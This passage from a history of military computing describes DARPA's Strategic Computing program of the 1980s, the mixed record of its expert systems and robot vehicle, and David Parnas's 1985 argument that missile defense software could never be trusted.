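A July 1983 version of the plan said that success would depend on "technological breakthroughs". Nobody can predict when a breakthrough will come, yet the applications needed several of them in the right order. Battle Management required large-vocabulary speech recognition, software that understood ordinary language, an expert system ten times the usual size, and parallel computers and chips to run it all. If five such components each had an independent 80% chance of arriving on time, the chance that all five would do so would be about 33% (0.8⁵). Salisbury writes that observers at the time worried that one early lapse would cascade through the whole program.

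Roland and Shiman point out a more immediate problem for the engineers building the applications, who had to start designing before the new components existed. They could wait for the research and risk having nothing to show, or use computers already on the market, in which case the application would no longer push researchers to do better.

DARPA did take precautions. It planned to build six to eight prototypes of general-purpose parallel computers and continue with the best two or three, so no single design had to succeed. It also wrote in the plan that the applications might change and that the timelines left room for new opportunities. This made the research safer but made it harder to hold DARPA to its promises, because it could move a milestone and still be following the plan. The budget was flexible too. DARPA estimated the cost of the first five years at about $500 million in one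 chapter and $600 million in the summary, and funding from 1987 on would depend on progress. A late breakthrough could therefore reduce the program's budget as well as delay its schedule.

### The critics, and the case for aiming high

Before the plan was finished, Cooper paid for a Defense Science Board study of how the military could use the new computers. A DARPA program manager was its executive secretary. The board reported in December 1984, when the program was already running, and endorsed the three applications.

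Two members had serious doubts. Frederick Brooks, who had led software development for IBM's System/360 computers, thought the plan favored "the glamorous and speculative" over what was achievable. He recommended powerful microcomputers, which the commercial market was already improving. Robert Everett, the president of MITRE and a veteran of SAGE, thought the armed forces needed a better understanding of their own problems more than computing power. The two men's backgrounds make it hard to dismiss their objections as hostility to military computing, but the objections appeared too late and too deep in the report to have much effect.

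The public criticism came from Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility (CPSR). The group began in October 1981 as an electronic discussion group at Xerox's research center in Palo Alto, where Conway also worked at the time, and became a formal organization in March 1983. Its members were mainly worried about computers in nuclear weapons systems, as Computer Professionals Against ABM had been in 1969. One member, Severo Ornstein, knew how researchers wrote funding proposals to DARPA because he had worked with Kahn in the 1960s on the technical parts of the proposal that won the contract to build the ARPANET, the forerunner of the internet.

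In 1984 Ornstein, the computer scientist Brian Cantwell Smith and the anthropologist Lucy Suchman published an assessment of Strategic Computing in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*. They found the program naive and too optimistic, and saw in it "a common if regrettable tendency to exaggerate in scientific proposals" (quoted in Salisbury). They also argued that AI systems, like other complex software, were unreliable and could act inappropriately in situations their designers had not foreseen, so they should not make decisions where a mistake could be catastrophic.

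The argument about unforeseen situations challenged a central part of DARPA's case, because DARPA had presented AI as the remedy for them. Its example was a radar that tracked aircraft automatically. In a recent conflict, enemy planes approached in groups of four and then split up in four directions. The radar followed the middle of the group and lost all four planes. Programmers at home needed several days to write a correction and get it to the field. DARPA suggested that with an expert system, people could change the rules quickly and ask the machine to explain its reasoning.

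That would have helped after the first failure, once somebody had understood the trick, but it would not have prevented that failure, because no rule covered planes that split up. A commander relying on automated warning of a nuclear attack is less likely than a radar crew to get a second chance. CPSR was right about this limit, although it matters much less for a program that drafts plans for a staff to check than for one that acts by itself. Its members feared that programs that act by themselves were coming, and asked who would write the rules of engagement if the robot scout became a robot tank. Many also suspected that Strategic Computing was a cover for President Reagan's missile defense plan, whose software became the subject of a separate dispute in 1985.

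DARPA's 1983 plan, which appeared before the assessment, said the agency had chosen applications that demanded an "aggressive but feasible" level of performance to pull research forward. It also argued that full-scale trials would expose problems that did not show up in laboratory models. This is a sensible way to run research, since a team that aims for 10,000 words and reaches 5,000 may learn more than one that aims for 1,000 and gets there. Salisbury judges the program a failure by its original goals but accepts that it produced smaller successes.

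DARPA used the same numbers to push its researchers and to tell Congress what to expect. Cooper had put the applications in the plan because Congress wanted to know what the armed forces would get for the money. A target can be useful to researchers even if they miss it, but if every missed target is defended that way, no result can count against the program. DARPA could have avoided this problem by saying which goals it expected to meet and which it had set mainly to push the researchers.

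Few computer scientists challenged DARPA's exaggerated claims. Roland and Shiman found that researchers welcomed the funding and doubted the claims, but considered the exaggeration DARPA's problem. The money was new and didn't reduce anyone's existing grant, and researchers worried more about whether the usual universities would get most of it.

An Air Force laboratory made promises similar to DARPA's. Its commander, Colonel Carl O'Berry, said in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Harvest and Seedtime in C3I* (1985) that the next few years would bring "absolutely amazing" demonstrations of battle management. The laboratory thought it could cut the planning cycle for air missions from 24 hours to minutes.

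## What Strategic Computing's expert systems delivered, 1984 to 1993

Before DARPA planned Strategic Computing, the Navy had a small expert system for officers in combat. STAMMER2, a prototype from the Naval Ocean Systems Center in San Diego, took in radar contacts, intercepted signals and messages from other ships, and applied rules to identify each contact. For example, it might conclude that a ship keeping to a merchant lane was a merchant ship. Each conclusion had a confidence value between -1 and 1, and the user could ask for the reasons for it, as with MYCIN.

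*Evaluation of the Artificial Intelligence Program STAMMER2 in the Tactical Situation Assessment* (Ferranti, 1981) proposed testing the program in three stages. Evaluators would first compare its reading of fixed snapshots of a situation with an officer's. Next, a computer war game would feed it a changing situation until it could no longer keep up. In the last stage, the only one that could show whether the program improved decisions, two teams of officers would fight each other, sometimes with STAMMER2 and sometimes without it, and evaluators would compare the outcomes.

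Ferranti carried out a simplified version of the war game stage. Eight officers watched a scripted game in which three American warships patrolled a shipping lane, then filled out a questionnaire. They rated STAMMER2's usefulness at 7.75 out of 10 on average. They disliked the display, which kept every old report on the screen and had become unreadable by the game's 45th minute. When the same radar signal arrived from two directions, the officers could locate the transmitter by seeing where the two lines crossed. STAMMER2 treated the reports separately because it had no rule for combining them.

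Ferranti admitted that the trial had "no clear measures of operational effectiveness". Strategic Computing had far more money, but the evaluations of its applications rarely had such measures either.

### FRESH at Pacific Fleet headquarters

DARPA split its naval battle management application into one system for headquarters and another for ships. The headquarters system, for the Pacific Fleet at Pearl Harbor, was supposed to have five expert systems. The first, the Force Requirements Expert System (FRESH), tracked which tasks each ship was ready for and helped the staff choose a replacement when one broke down. The other four were to compare American and enemy strength, simulate campaigns, write operation plans and help with strategy for the whole theater. Work on the strength comparison began in August 1987, nearly a year late, and work on the other three began only in 1988.

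The developers, Texas Instruments and a smaller company, BTG, worked in a test bed near the operational headquarters. According to Roland and Shiman, experienced officers and technicians tried the software there and told the developers what to change. The Navy set the requirements, so DARPA did not have to guess what a fleet staff needed. The test bed was ready in March 1986, and the first FRESH prototype was installed in June. DARPA and Navy leaders saw a successful demonstration in August.

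The most detailed account of FRESH in use is *System Input/Output Changes Required to Export the Force Requirements Expert System (FRESH)* (Sherwood, 1988), a master's thesis by a Navy supply officer who visited Pearl Harbor. It describes a process that began when a ship reported a breakdown or a change in its readiness. FRESH compared the ship's rating with a threshold the staff had set and raised an alert if the ship fell short. It could then rank possible replacements and explain the ranking. It took account of each ship's equipment, position and fuel costs, and of Navy limits on time away from home, which capped deployments at six months and required twelve months between them.

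In one sample problem, the cruiser *Worden* is about to leave Pearl Harbor for a passage through the Sea of Japan when its air search radar fails. An officer can ask FRESH how long the repair will take, which other cruisers in port have the same radar, what the *Halsey* and the *Fox* are scheduled to do, how much fuel the *Halsey* has and whether its radar works. Without such a program, someone would have to look up each answer in a different report. Sherwood thought FRESH worked best on questions like these, including hypothetical ones such as what would happen if one ship replaced another.

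FRESH was much weaker at making schedules. It was meant to produce five-year plans from which the staff would prepare the schedule for each quarter. In practice the staff wrote the quarterly schedules by hand, which could take weeks or months, and FRESH extended them into the future. It also assumed that a carrier's escorts would always deploy with the same carrier, although destroyers and carriers need maintenance at different times.

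The officers also pointed out that FRESH's main operational product, a daily list of ships in poor condition for the staff meeting, gave each ship's rating but not its cause. A bad rating could mean a broken engine or a missed training exercise, so the staff had to go back to the computer to find out. A fix was under way in 1988. The developers sent new software every 45 to 90 days, so complaints like this could lead to changes fairly quickly.

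The worst problem was the data. FRESH assumed that every ship had the same equipment as the first ship of its class. The Navy office that kept the master equipment file thought that, five years after construction of a class began, later ships would share at most half of the first ship's equipment. An officer could therefore pick a replacement ship for equipment it did not carry. The database also had duplicates, errors and blanks. When FRESH gave a wrong answer, the developers often couldn't tell whether the program or the data was at fault, which nearly doubled the time they needed to find a solution. They also told Sherwood that they could hardly test any part of the program fully, because users could ask it an almost unlimited number of questions. A rule-based program with flexible queries thus already had a testing problem that is usually associated with language models.

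### The figure of 90 minutes

The figures for the program's best-known result come from Roland and Shiman, who write that by 1987 FRESH was doing in 90 minutes "tasks that would usually take" the fleet's staff 15 hours. In that sentence they do not say which tasks these were, who timed them or how often. The Good Science Project, an American organization concerned with science funding, repeats the shorter time as "as little as 90 minutes" in its account of DARPA's military applications, without giving a source.

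A tenfold saving is believable, at least for some tasks. Sherwood watched FRESH handle ship breakdowns in minutes, work that had taken several hours by hand. The Atlantic Fleet had no such program, and finding one replacement ship there could take several people a full working day or more.

These accounts do not show whether FRESH chose better replacements than the staff did. Sherwood wrote that an expert system should match the staff in both speed and quality, and that preliminary results showed FRESH did so, but the only evidence offered was the time saved. The thesis was not designed to prove that FRESH was effective. The test bed received the same data as the headquarters, so evaluators could have given the staff and FRESH the same breakdowns and asked senior officers to judge the choices without knowing who or what had made them. None of the accounts describes such a comparison.

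Roland and Shiman also report that the Navy routinely used FRESH by 1987 to monitor its ships in the Pacific. A few months later, Sherwood called FRESH's operational uses "very limited, as would be expected" of a prototype. Both accounts can be right, because producing a daily list of ships in poor condition is routine use but much more limited than planning a fleet's operations.

### What it would take to move FRESH

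Sherwood's main question was whether the Atlantic Fleet could use the program too. Most of the data would not be an obstacle, because FRESH relied on standard reports that both fleets already sent. The Atlantic staff did want changes to what came out of it:

| Change for the Atlantic Fleet | Sherwood's estimate of the work |
|---|---|
| Send approved schedules down to the ships automatically | 6 person-months |
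| Show smaller seas, such as the Mediterranean, in enough detail | 3 person-months, after a memory upgrade |
| Add ships from other NATO countries as possible replacements | 9 to 12 person-months |
| Include or exclude each NATO country's ships in a crisis | 6 person-months |

These modest amounts didn't cover the whole job, because Sherwood examined only FRESH's inputs and outputs, not its rules. A Texas Instruments engineer had built those rules from interviews with Pacific Fleet officers. The Atlantic Fleet made scheduling decisions less centrally, and its commander was also responsible for NATO forces. Someone would have had to check whether the Pacific officers' rules still gave good advice there.

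The estimates are also the work of one student, Sherwood, because Texas Instruments would not give a price without a contract. Sherwood had no money to visit the Atlantic headquarters and relied on letters and phone calls. The officers there said they were too busy scheduling ships by hand to help much with the research. They were keen to have FRESH, but the transfer needed money from Congress, and Sherwood doubted it would come.

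### The aircraft carrier and the Army corps

The shipboard system grew out of work Carnegie Mellon University had been doing with the Navy since the 1970s. It was meant to watch for threats to a carrier group and suggest responses. One component was to interview the ship's experts and turn their answers into rules, which might have shortened a process that usually took years.

The Navy installed the system on the carrier *Carl Vinson* in early 1986. After exercises in May, the Navy decided that it was useful, and the ship took an improved version on a six-month deployment in the western Pacific. Its use by ordinary crews at sea is better evidence than a laboratory demonstration. But the system could not keep up with events in real time, which was a serious weakness because it was meant to warn of attacks.

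Secrecy made the system harder to improve. The Carnegie Mellon researchers neither had nor wanted security clearances, so they could not see the information their system used and wrote the software with made-up data. Twice a year they sent a new version to the Naval Ocean Systems Center, which added the real information. The Navy removed everything secret before sending the software back. The researchers therefore never saw directly how their rules worked on real cases, whereas Pacific Fleet officers could point to a bad answer on the screen.

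The Army joined the program in 1985 with AirLand Battle Management, named after its plan for fighting in Europe. A corps staff needed three days to prepare a battle plan, and the new software was supposed to reduce this to two hours. Separate expert systems would plan the movements of a corps, the movements of its divisions and its artillery fire.

The Army shared the cost and set up groups at Fort Leavenworth and elsewhere to collect expert knowledge. MITRE's early prototype, ANALYST, received enthusiastic reviews from a division in Washington state. In the fall of 1987, DARPA also demonstrated a program that could interpret vague questions from planners. None of this shows that a corps staff ever prepared a usable plan in two hours, and reviews from one division don't measure how fast a corps could plan. This evidence therefore doesn't settle whether the promised 97% cut in planning time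 was achieved. The Army did want the software, though it had not wanted DARPA's robot vehicle.

### The Pilot's Associate

The Pilot's Associate also had a willing customer in the Air Force, which had its own AI laboratories and took over much of the planning. In February 1986 DARPA chose two teams, giving $13.2 million to the one led by Lockheed and $8.8 million to the one led by McDonnell. Both companies paid half the costs themselves because they hoped the work would help them win the contract for the Air Force's next fighter.

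The design called for five expert systems, one each to plan the mission, check the aircraft for faults, assess threats, recommend tactics and handle communication with the pilot. The contract gave few details of what they had to achieve. An Air Force scientist quoted by Roland and Shiman called the statement of work "an almost philosophical document", and thought this gave the researchers useful freedom to discover what was possible.

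Lockheed demonstrated its version in a simulated cockpit in March 1988. According to the Good Science Project, the software dealt with a stuck fuel valve, made a new plan when the mission changed, advised the pilot on how to evade an attack and released flares. It needed 180 minutes of computing for 30 minutes of flight, so in real combat its advice on evading a missile would have come too late to save the pilot.

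The Air Force was pleased even though the prototype was six times too slow. This was reasonable for a prototype when computers were improving so quickly. The developers had not used the fastest machines available, and they expected parallel computers to close the gap from about 1990. The Air Force wanted a version that could fly within three years. In November 1989, another demonstration showed that the software could reason with imperfect sensor data. By then, the developers had also rewritten some of it in faster programming languages.

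The remaining problems were mainly about coordination and prediction rather than speed. Each expert system pursued its own objective, so together they sometimes gave the pilot conflicting advice. For example, the tactics system might recommend full power to escape a missile while the fault-checking system recommended less power to save a failing engine, even if both were following their rules correctly. Lockheed's engineers responded with a "plan and goal graph", which helped the software infer the pilot's intentions and fit its advice to them. This was a real advance in getting several expert systems to work together, but the software still could not reliably recognize certain maneuvers or predict where they would leave the aircraft.

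The project also lacked a good way to check its software. Captain Sheila Banks and Major Carl Lizza, who worked on it for the Air Force, wrote in 1991 that verification (checking that software meets its specification) and validation (checking that it does what its users need) lacked techniques and were "quickly becoming a program issue". The loose contract had helped the researchers early on, but it left the verifiers with little to check the software against. Because five sets of rules acted at once, the verifiers also had to consider combinations that no single specialist had described.

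The project ended around 1991 without its software reaching a standard cockpit. The demonstrations of 1988 and 1989 showed that the software could handle prepared situations. DARPA had promised in 1983 to compare pilots with and without the system, but the demonstrations did not do this, so they did not show that pilots made better decisions with it.

### How demonstrations took over the robot vehicle

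The history of the Autonomous Land Vehicle, the robot scout, shows how a demonstration schedule can come to control research. Clinton Kelly, who ran the project at DARPA, asked computer vision experts what they could achieve by when. He thought their answers were too cautious and "sort of added twenty percent to them". The researchers objected, and the two sides agreed on a schedule that the researchers still thought was too hard and Kelly thought was too easy.

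The contractor, Martin Marietta, started work in August 1984 and expected to give its first demonstration in late 1985. DARPA then added an earlier one for May 1985, perhaps to coincide with budget hearings in Congress. The engineers had no time to try new technology, so they bought most of the parts off the shelf.

The vehicle passed, following a road near Denver for 1,016 meters in 1,060 seconds, or about 3.5 kilometers an hour. DARPA said this was 100 times faster than any earlier autonomous vehicle. The rules let it drive up to a quarter of the course without its camera, and it used the camera for 870 meters. That November it passed again on a harder course, without that allowance. In December, DARPA added a yearly preview of the technology for the next full demonstration, and Kelly invited the press to watch some runs.

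Between these occasions the vehicle was unreliable. It had trouble with tree shadows and patches of fresh asphalt, and it could distinguish the road from the dirt beside it only until heavy vehicles tracked dirt onto the road. In the fall, low sunlight glittering off pebbles in the surface also caused problems. Martin Marietta's engineers found they needed different software for flat roads, hills and curves, and concentrated on whatever the next demonstration required. Another company's software for avoiding obstacles worked on roads but not in a parking lot.

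The vehicle was also meant to let university researchers test new ideas, but the engineers had little time for that. They ran over 400 tests in the two months before the June 1986 demonstration alone. Carnegie Mellon eventually built its own vehicle from a Chevrolet van, designed to go slowly and to be tested out of public view, so that the university could pass on what worked to the larger vehicle. The larger vehicle improved a good deal, and by the summer of 1987 it could steer around bushes and gullies on open ground.

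That fall, a panel of officials and researchers reviewed the project. Takeo Kanade of Carnegie Mellon praised Martin Marietta's efforts but called the program "too much demo-driven". DARPA dropped the milestones and canceled the project in April 1988. The Army had never said it needed a robot scout, and one officer complained that a big, slow, white vehicle would be an easy target.

The demonstrations were genuine. The vehicle covered the distance, and the rules stated how much help it could have. The demonstrations also forced the engineers to combine all the parts early, which exposed faults that separate laboratories might have missed. But passing showed only that the vehicle could drive a particular road in particular conditions, and preparing to pass used up the time the engineers needed to make it work elsewhere.

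### Was the program a failure?

Roland and Shiman call the program's record in AI "mixed". Its largest failure was in expert systems. DARPA had hoped for a general-purpose tool that any application could load with its own rules, and paid two companies to build one. Neither company produced one that the military applications could use, so developers built their systems case by case. Edward Feigenbaum, who had told Congress in 1983 that reasoning machines were inevitable, later conceded that the first generation of expert systems was narrow, brittle and isolated. Computer vision did even worse, and by 1987 DARPA had dropped its goal of reconnaissance in a changing environment.

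Speech recognition did much better. In 1983, DARPA set a goal of recognizing a vocabulary of 1,000 words by 1988. In 1987, Carnegie Mellon had a system that could do this with 95% accuracy. Roland and Shiman say it ran at "10 times real time", which normally means that each second of speech took ten seconds to process, whereas the Good Science Project says it kept up with the speaker.

Salisbury is harsher, concluding that the program "over-promised and under-delivered" despite costing more than $1 billion. Salisbury finds its successes in speech and language less impressive given that cost. This is a fair judgment of the whole program, but the money also paid for chips, parallel computers and a robot vehicle. In 1987, DARPA spent $102.3 million on Strategic Computing, of which $22.9 million, or about 22%, went to the AI research program. The AI figure excludes applications, so it doesn't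 capture the full cost of the expert systems, but it suggests that they cost far less than $1 billion.

Some people who worked on the program blame Congress, and budget cuts probably explain part of the delay, but not why FRESH had the wrong equipment lists or why the Pilot's Associate contradicted itself. The administration asked for $142 million for 1986. After cuts and a compulsory grant to a university computing center, DARPA had $104 million to spend. Some of the applications never got the parallel computers planned for them.

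The Good Science Project makes the best case for the defense. It counts the naval systems as a clear success and argues that the Pilot's Associate did its job by showing researchers which technologies were missing. The second claim has some force, since Banks and Lizza said much the same while listing the gaps. The first depends heavily on the 90-minute figure, and Sherwood's account from the fleet headquarters is more cautious even though Sherwood wanted the Navy to buy more of the software. (Defenders got a stronger example in the early 1990s with DART, a logistics planner.)

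Spin-offs are also hard to credit to one program. The Good Science Project itself points out that researchers kept making progress on speech recognition in the late 1970s, after DARPA had cut most of its contracts in the field. More money surely helped in the 1980s, especially by paying for faster computers, but some of the progress would have come without it.

How much AI appears to have achieved can depend on what counts as AI. Roland and Shiman recount that a colleague asked Allen Newell, one of the field's founders, how much AI was in the Carnegie Mellon project that led to the *Carl Vinson*'s system. Newell, who had worked on the project, said "none". Many AI researchers stopped calling a technique AI once it was in use, which made the field's practical record look worse than it was.

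The critics from Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility were right about some of their fears. In the summer of 1986, DARPA added a "smart weapons" project to Strategic Computing, including an unmanned aircraft that would find and bomb targets deep in enemy territory. Roland and Shiman found that the program's connection to missile defense was looser than the critics had suspected. After the budget cuts, the missile defense office paid for some of DARPA's parallel computing projects, starting with $15.2 million in 1987, and in return DARPA helped with that office's troubled computer program.

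## Parnas's argument that missile defense software could not be trusted, 1985

In March 1983, President Reagan asked American scientists to find a way to make nuclear weapons "impotent and obsolete". The resulting plan to shoot down Soviet missiles in flight was the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), which newspapers called Star Wars. Mohr (1985) reported in *Scientist Quits Antimissile Panel, Saying Task Is Impossible* that its managers hoped to spend $33 billion over six years on research and testing. The scientist who quit, David Parnas, thought nobody would ever have good reason to trust the system's software.

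### What SDI needed from its software

*Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems* (Parnas, 1985) lists the software's tasks. The software had to warn of an attack, work out where it came from and what it was aimed at, and calculate the path of every missile. It had to tell warheads from decoys, assign each target to particular sensors and weapons, and control those weapons in detail. After each shot, it had to check whether the target had been destroyed. The system could attack while a missile's engines burned, while the warheads coasted through space, and as they came down.

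All this had to happen in a battle lasting roughly half an hour to an hour. SAGE had left the decision to attack to officers, but Parnas expected that people would have little chance to intervene in SDI, so the system would manage the battle with hardly any human decisions to support.

Nobody knew how big the program would be. The Fletcher panel, an earlier government study, had suggested 10 million lines of code. *Star Wars*, a book chapter on the responsibilities of computer scientists, quotes an estimate of up to 100 million from the magazine *Science*. An Air Force research center estimated 24.61 million, though the system had no design to justify such a precise figure. Parnas gave no estimate, and his argument didn't depend on one.

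### Parnas and the advisory panel

Parnas was a professor at the University of Victoria in Canada and an American citizen with a security clearance. He was best known for his work on dividing large programs into parts that people could write and change separately. He had consulted for the Naval Research Laboratory since 1972 and had helped develop software for the A-7 attack aircraft.

In May 1985, the SDI Organization invited Parnas to join its Panel on Computing in Support of Battle Management at $1,000 a day, he recalled in *SDI* (Parnas, 1988). The panel was supposed to recommend research that would solve the computing problems. After its first meeting, Parnas spent two weeks writing the problems down and concluded that the research would not solve them. He resigned on June 28, enclosing eight short essays with his letter. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Doubting Consultant Quits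 'Star Wars' Panel*, no other scientist hired by the organization was known to have quit.

Some of his opponents suspected political motives. John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, thought the critics were exaggerating their technical authority to help a cause they supported for other reasons. That description doesn't fit Parnas well, since he wrote that he had never objected to defense research, and he had earned part of his living from it for more than a decade. By 1987 he no longer wanted American military contracts, but he attributed this change to SDI itself. His resignation helped prompt a public debate at MIT, according to Bowyer (2002), and in December 1985 he argued his case before a Senate subcommittee.

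### The argument

The core of the essays comes down to five premises and a conclusion:

1. A defense that makes nuclear weapons obsolete needs software that people can trust to work the first time they need it.
2. Nobody can write a reliable specification for that software, because it depends on what the enemy will do.
3. Nobody can test the software under realistic conditions before a nuclear war.
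4. The battle will be too short for programmers to find and repair faults while it lasts.
5. Large programs have become reliable only through realistic testing and repair in use.

Therefore nobody could have well-founded confidence in the software, however good its programmers were.

Critics of the Safeguard missile defense had already used the third premise in 1969. The second was less familiar. A specification is a statement of what a program must do, and Parnas pointed out that programmers cannot write one for aiming weapons without making assumptions about the target. These assumptions determine how often the program takes a measurement, how it filters out noise and what it counts as a warhead. Suppose the program recognizes decoy balloons because they cool faster than warheads. If the enemy puts a small heater in each balloon, the program can follow its specification and still waste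 its shots on them.

The enemy would also decide which parts of the defense survived. Engineers know how to build computers that keep working after a breakdown, but Parnas had seen this succeed only under four conditions: the designers could predict the likely failures from experience, failures were rare and unrelated, the system had spare capacity, and missing a deadline did no lasting harm. A nuclear attack would violate all four. *Scientist Assails 'Star Wars' Plan* (Gordon, 1985) reports that Parnas later told the senators his criticism covered decentralized designs as well as centralized ones.

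Parnas argued from what he had seen of software repairs in the services. The Navy flew programmers out to ships by helicopter, and trucks that had carried computers in Vietnam still had debugging notes on their walls. Software makers released a program once they were finding new errors slowly enough to satisfy management, without knowing it was correct, and users then found more errors. This works tolerably for most software, but SDI's users would have only one battle to find them.

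After newspapers reported that Parnas had called the task impossible, McCarthy countered in a draft *Statement on SDI* (1985) that no principle of computer science prevents people from writing 10 million correct lines of code. Parnas replied in an email digest, Neumann's *Forum on Risks to the Public in Computer Systems* (1985), that his argument was weaker, "that we cannot know that the program has been debugged".

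Parnas was less careful when he told the Los Angeles Times that he didn't believe anybody was going to build the system. His weaker claim, that no one could know whether it would work, is easier to defend than this prediction. It is also enough to defeat Reagan's goal, because a government that could not tell whether its defense worked would have to keep its missiles.

Parnas's argument does not rule out every possible goal for a missile defense. McCarthy noted in *Computing for SDI* (1985), a set of draft letters, that a defense does not have to be perfect to deter an attack. Jim Horning, a computer scientist who spent a day with the panel that August, was surprised that its members thought they could make the problem easier by requiring less reliability. The first premise is therefore the easiest to dispute. It comes from a president's speech rather than from computer science, and anyone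 who wants less from a missile defense than Reagan did can reject it.

### Why a program can surprise its makers

A bridge that holds 10 tons and 12 tons will also hold 11. Its behavior is continuous, meaning that a small change in load causes only a small change in how much it bends. Engineers can therefore test a few loads and trust the mathematics for those in between.

Software gives no such guarantee. If a programmer stores the number of tracked objects in three digits, the program may work with 998 or 999 objects but read 1,000 as zero. Running it successfully with fewer objects would not reveal the error.

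Testers also cannot try every case. A program whose behavior depends on 100 yes-or-no conditions has 2¹⁰⁰ possible combinations of them, which would take about 40 trillion years to test at a billion per second. Computer chips have huge numbers of states too, but Parnas explained that they consist largely of many copies of small circuits, and engineers can test one small circuit completely, whereas programs seldom contain such repetition.

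Parnas had spent much of his career working out how to divide programs well into small modules that programmers can analyze one at a time, and he thought this helped. But faults also arise from interactions between modules, especially when several computers run at once and events can arrive in any order. A few years earlier, an unlucky sequence of events in the space shuttle's computers had prevented a launch despite extensive testing.

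The contrast with bridges can be exaggerated, since much of a tracking program is smooth arithmetic that behaves predictably between test points, but nobody knows where its output will change abruptly. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) similarly wrote in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that programs fail because of particular, non-obvious combinations of events, not because some measurable strain gets too large. An engineer unsure about a bridge can make it twice as strong as necessary, but there is no obvious way to do the same for a program.

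They also cite data from some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in roughly 5,000 years of running. An office could tolerate such a fault indefinitely. But a missile defense system would face conditions during a nuclear attack that never occur in ordinary running, and its rarest faults might then cause errors more often.

### What a test can establish

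If a program has the same chance *p* of failing in every realistic trial, and the trials are independent, its chance of passing *n* trials in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below *p*, testers need enough trials without a failure that a program with failure rate *p* would have less than a 5% chance of passing them all. That takes about 3/*p* trials, because the natural logarithm of 20 is close to 3.

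For a failure rate of 1%, the formula gives 300 trials. A program that fails once in a hundred attacks has about a 4.9% chance of getting through 300 without a failure. Ladkin and Littlewood (2015), in *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software*, give the same figure, and about 460 trials for 99% confidence. Shorter runs of success show much less:

| Realistic trials, all successful | Failure rate that testers can rule out with 95% confidence |
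|---|---|
| 0 | None |
| 1 | Above 95% |
| 10 | Above 26% |
| 300 | Above 1% |
| 3,000 | Above 0.1% |

The top row shows the situation Parnas expected for SDI. Without realistic trials, there are no results to distinguish a program that always works from one that never does. A trial here means a whole attack, with hundreds of warheads, decoys and an enemy trying to blind the sensors. Shooting down one cooperative target would test some of the parts but would not count as one of the 300 trials.

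Commander James Offutt, the SDI official who received the resignation letter, told Mohr that computer simulation could provide realistic testing. McCarthy also wanted simulated attacks, more demanding than any real one. Computers are now fast enough to run 300 simulated attacks, or 300,000, without difficulty. But these runs show how reliable the software is only against attacks like those in the simulator. If the simulator's designers did not think of heated balloons, the software can pass every run and still fail in a real attack that uses them.

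Ladkin and Littlewood insist that inputs must have exactly the same distribution in testing as in use. They also describe a case in which developers had deliberately avoided using GPS signals and assured assessors that their software did not depend on them. When the assessors switched on a GPS jammer, the software soon stopped working properly. Simulating the expected inputs would never have revealed this dependence, because everyone involved believed that GPS was irrelevant.

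The best counterexample at the time came from Martin Moore, a software analyst, in Neumann's digest. Moore had written most of the central software for a system at Cape Canaveral that destroys rockets when they veer toward populated areas. Nobody could test it fully without blowing up a rocket, yet Moore judged the risk of failure acceptably low. This shows that people can reasonably trust some software without a full test. However, the range crew knew the rocket, owned all the equipment and faced no opponent, so they could specify and rehearse most of what mattered, much more than is possible for a missile defense.

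Horning recorded that members of the panel also suggested putting the software into orbit five or ten years before the weapons and watching how it behaved. Somebody objected that this would not test the parts that mattered most. It would resemble the experience of NORAD's warning crews, who had learned a great deal about false alarms over the years but nothing about an actual attack.

When engineers cannot test a product directly, they often rely on experience with similar products. Littlewood and Strigini offer a formula for this. If a development method has succeeded in all *n* previous uses and nothing else is known about it, the chance that it succeeds next time is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). Ten successes out of ten give 92%, which is encouraging but far from the confidence people want in a nuclear defense. With no previous uses the formula gives 50%, which reflects only a lack of evidence.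 Parnas had made the same point when he argued that good methods worked best for people who had built a similar system before, and that nobody had built one like SDI's.

### Program proofs, then and now

A mathematical proof that a program meets its specification for every possible input would avoid the 40 trillion years of testing. But in 1985, the proofs Parnas had seen covered programs well under 500 lines long that did easily defined mathematical tasks. He also doubted long proofs in general, because mathematicians publish errors and nobody but the author would read a proof about missile defense. He knew of only one attempt to prove that a program would give the right answer after a hardware failure, and it rested on very unrealistic assumptions.

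McCarthy was more hopeful. The drafts in *Computing for SDI* propose computer-checked proofs and point out that researchers would have time to develop the methods while others built the weapons.

McCarthy turned out to be right about the method. In 2009 an Australian team completed a computer-checked proof for seL4, the core of an operating system, which had about 8,700 lines of C, more than 17 times the limit Parnas described. A French group led by Xavier Leroy did the same for CompCert, a compiler, proving that the machine code it produces behaves as the original C program should. Computer checking also resolves most of Parnas's worry about unread proofs, because the checker goes through every step. As late as 1993, Littlewood and Strigini thought that proofs might one day give nearly complete assurance for small, well-understood problems but that no such problems yet existed, though an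 operating system's core is arguably one now.

Parnas's fifth premise, that software becomes reliable only through modifications made in use, is therefore weaker than it was, because these programs became very reliable largely by other means. A proof could have caught the three-digit counter before anyone ran the program. Size is still an obstacle, since 10 million lines would be over 1,000 times as many as seL4 had, but better tools can reduce that obstacle.

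The second premise has hardly changed. The seL4 proof shows that the code meets a specification, which the designers were free to write because they decided what their operating system should do. Missile defense programmers would not have that freedom. They could validly prove that a program fires at every object that cools slowly, but it would still fire at decoys fitted with heaters. Littlewood and Strigini regard this as the more fundamental limit. A proof is about a formal description of the product and its surroundings, and it cannot show that the description matches the real world.

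Parnas made a related objection to "automatic programming", in which people write only a specification and a computer produces the program. He wrote that since the 1940s the term had been a flattering name for whatever programming language came next. He underestimated how far automatic programming would go, since language models now write working programs from a few sentences of English. But he is still right that it does not help people who lack the information to write a specification they can trust.

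Parnas added that he could not build the system even with all the resources he wanted, and that he did not expect 20 years of research to change this. More than 40 years later, programmers could write much of the software with far fewer errors, but they would know little more about an enemy's decoys.

### His critique of artificial intelligence

Some of SDI's planners hoped that AI would handle whatever they could not specify. Parnas replied that people used the term for two different things, which he called AI-1 and AI-2. AI-1 meant applying computers to problems that previously only human intelligence could solve. AI-2 was the technique behind expert systems, which meant writing specialists' rules of thumb, or heuristics, into a program. A speech recognizer built on probability theory was AI-1 but not AI-2.

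Parnas had seen excellent AI-1 work, but each program succeeded through close study of one problem, and he found no general method that could be applied to SDI. He considered AI-2 dangerous because people can do things without knowing how they do them, so the rules that experts give are inconsistent, incomplete and often inaccurate. *The Real Risks of Artificial Intelligence* (Parnas, 2017) describes how he was taught to write character-recognition programs by asking readers how they told an 8 from a B. Their rules consistently failed when programmers tried them.

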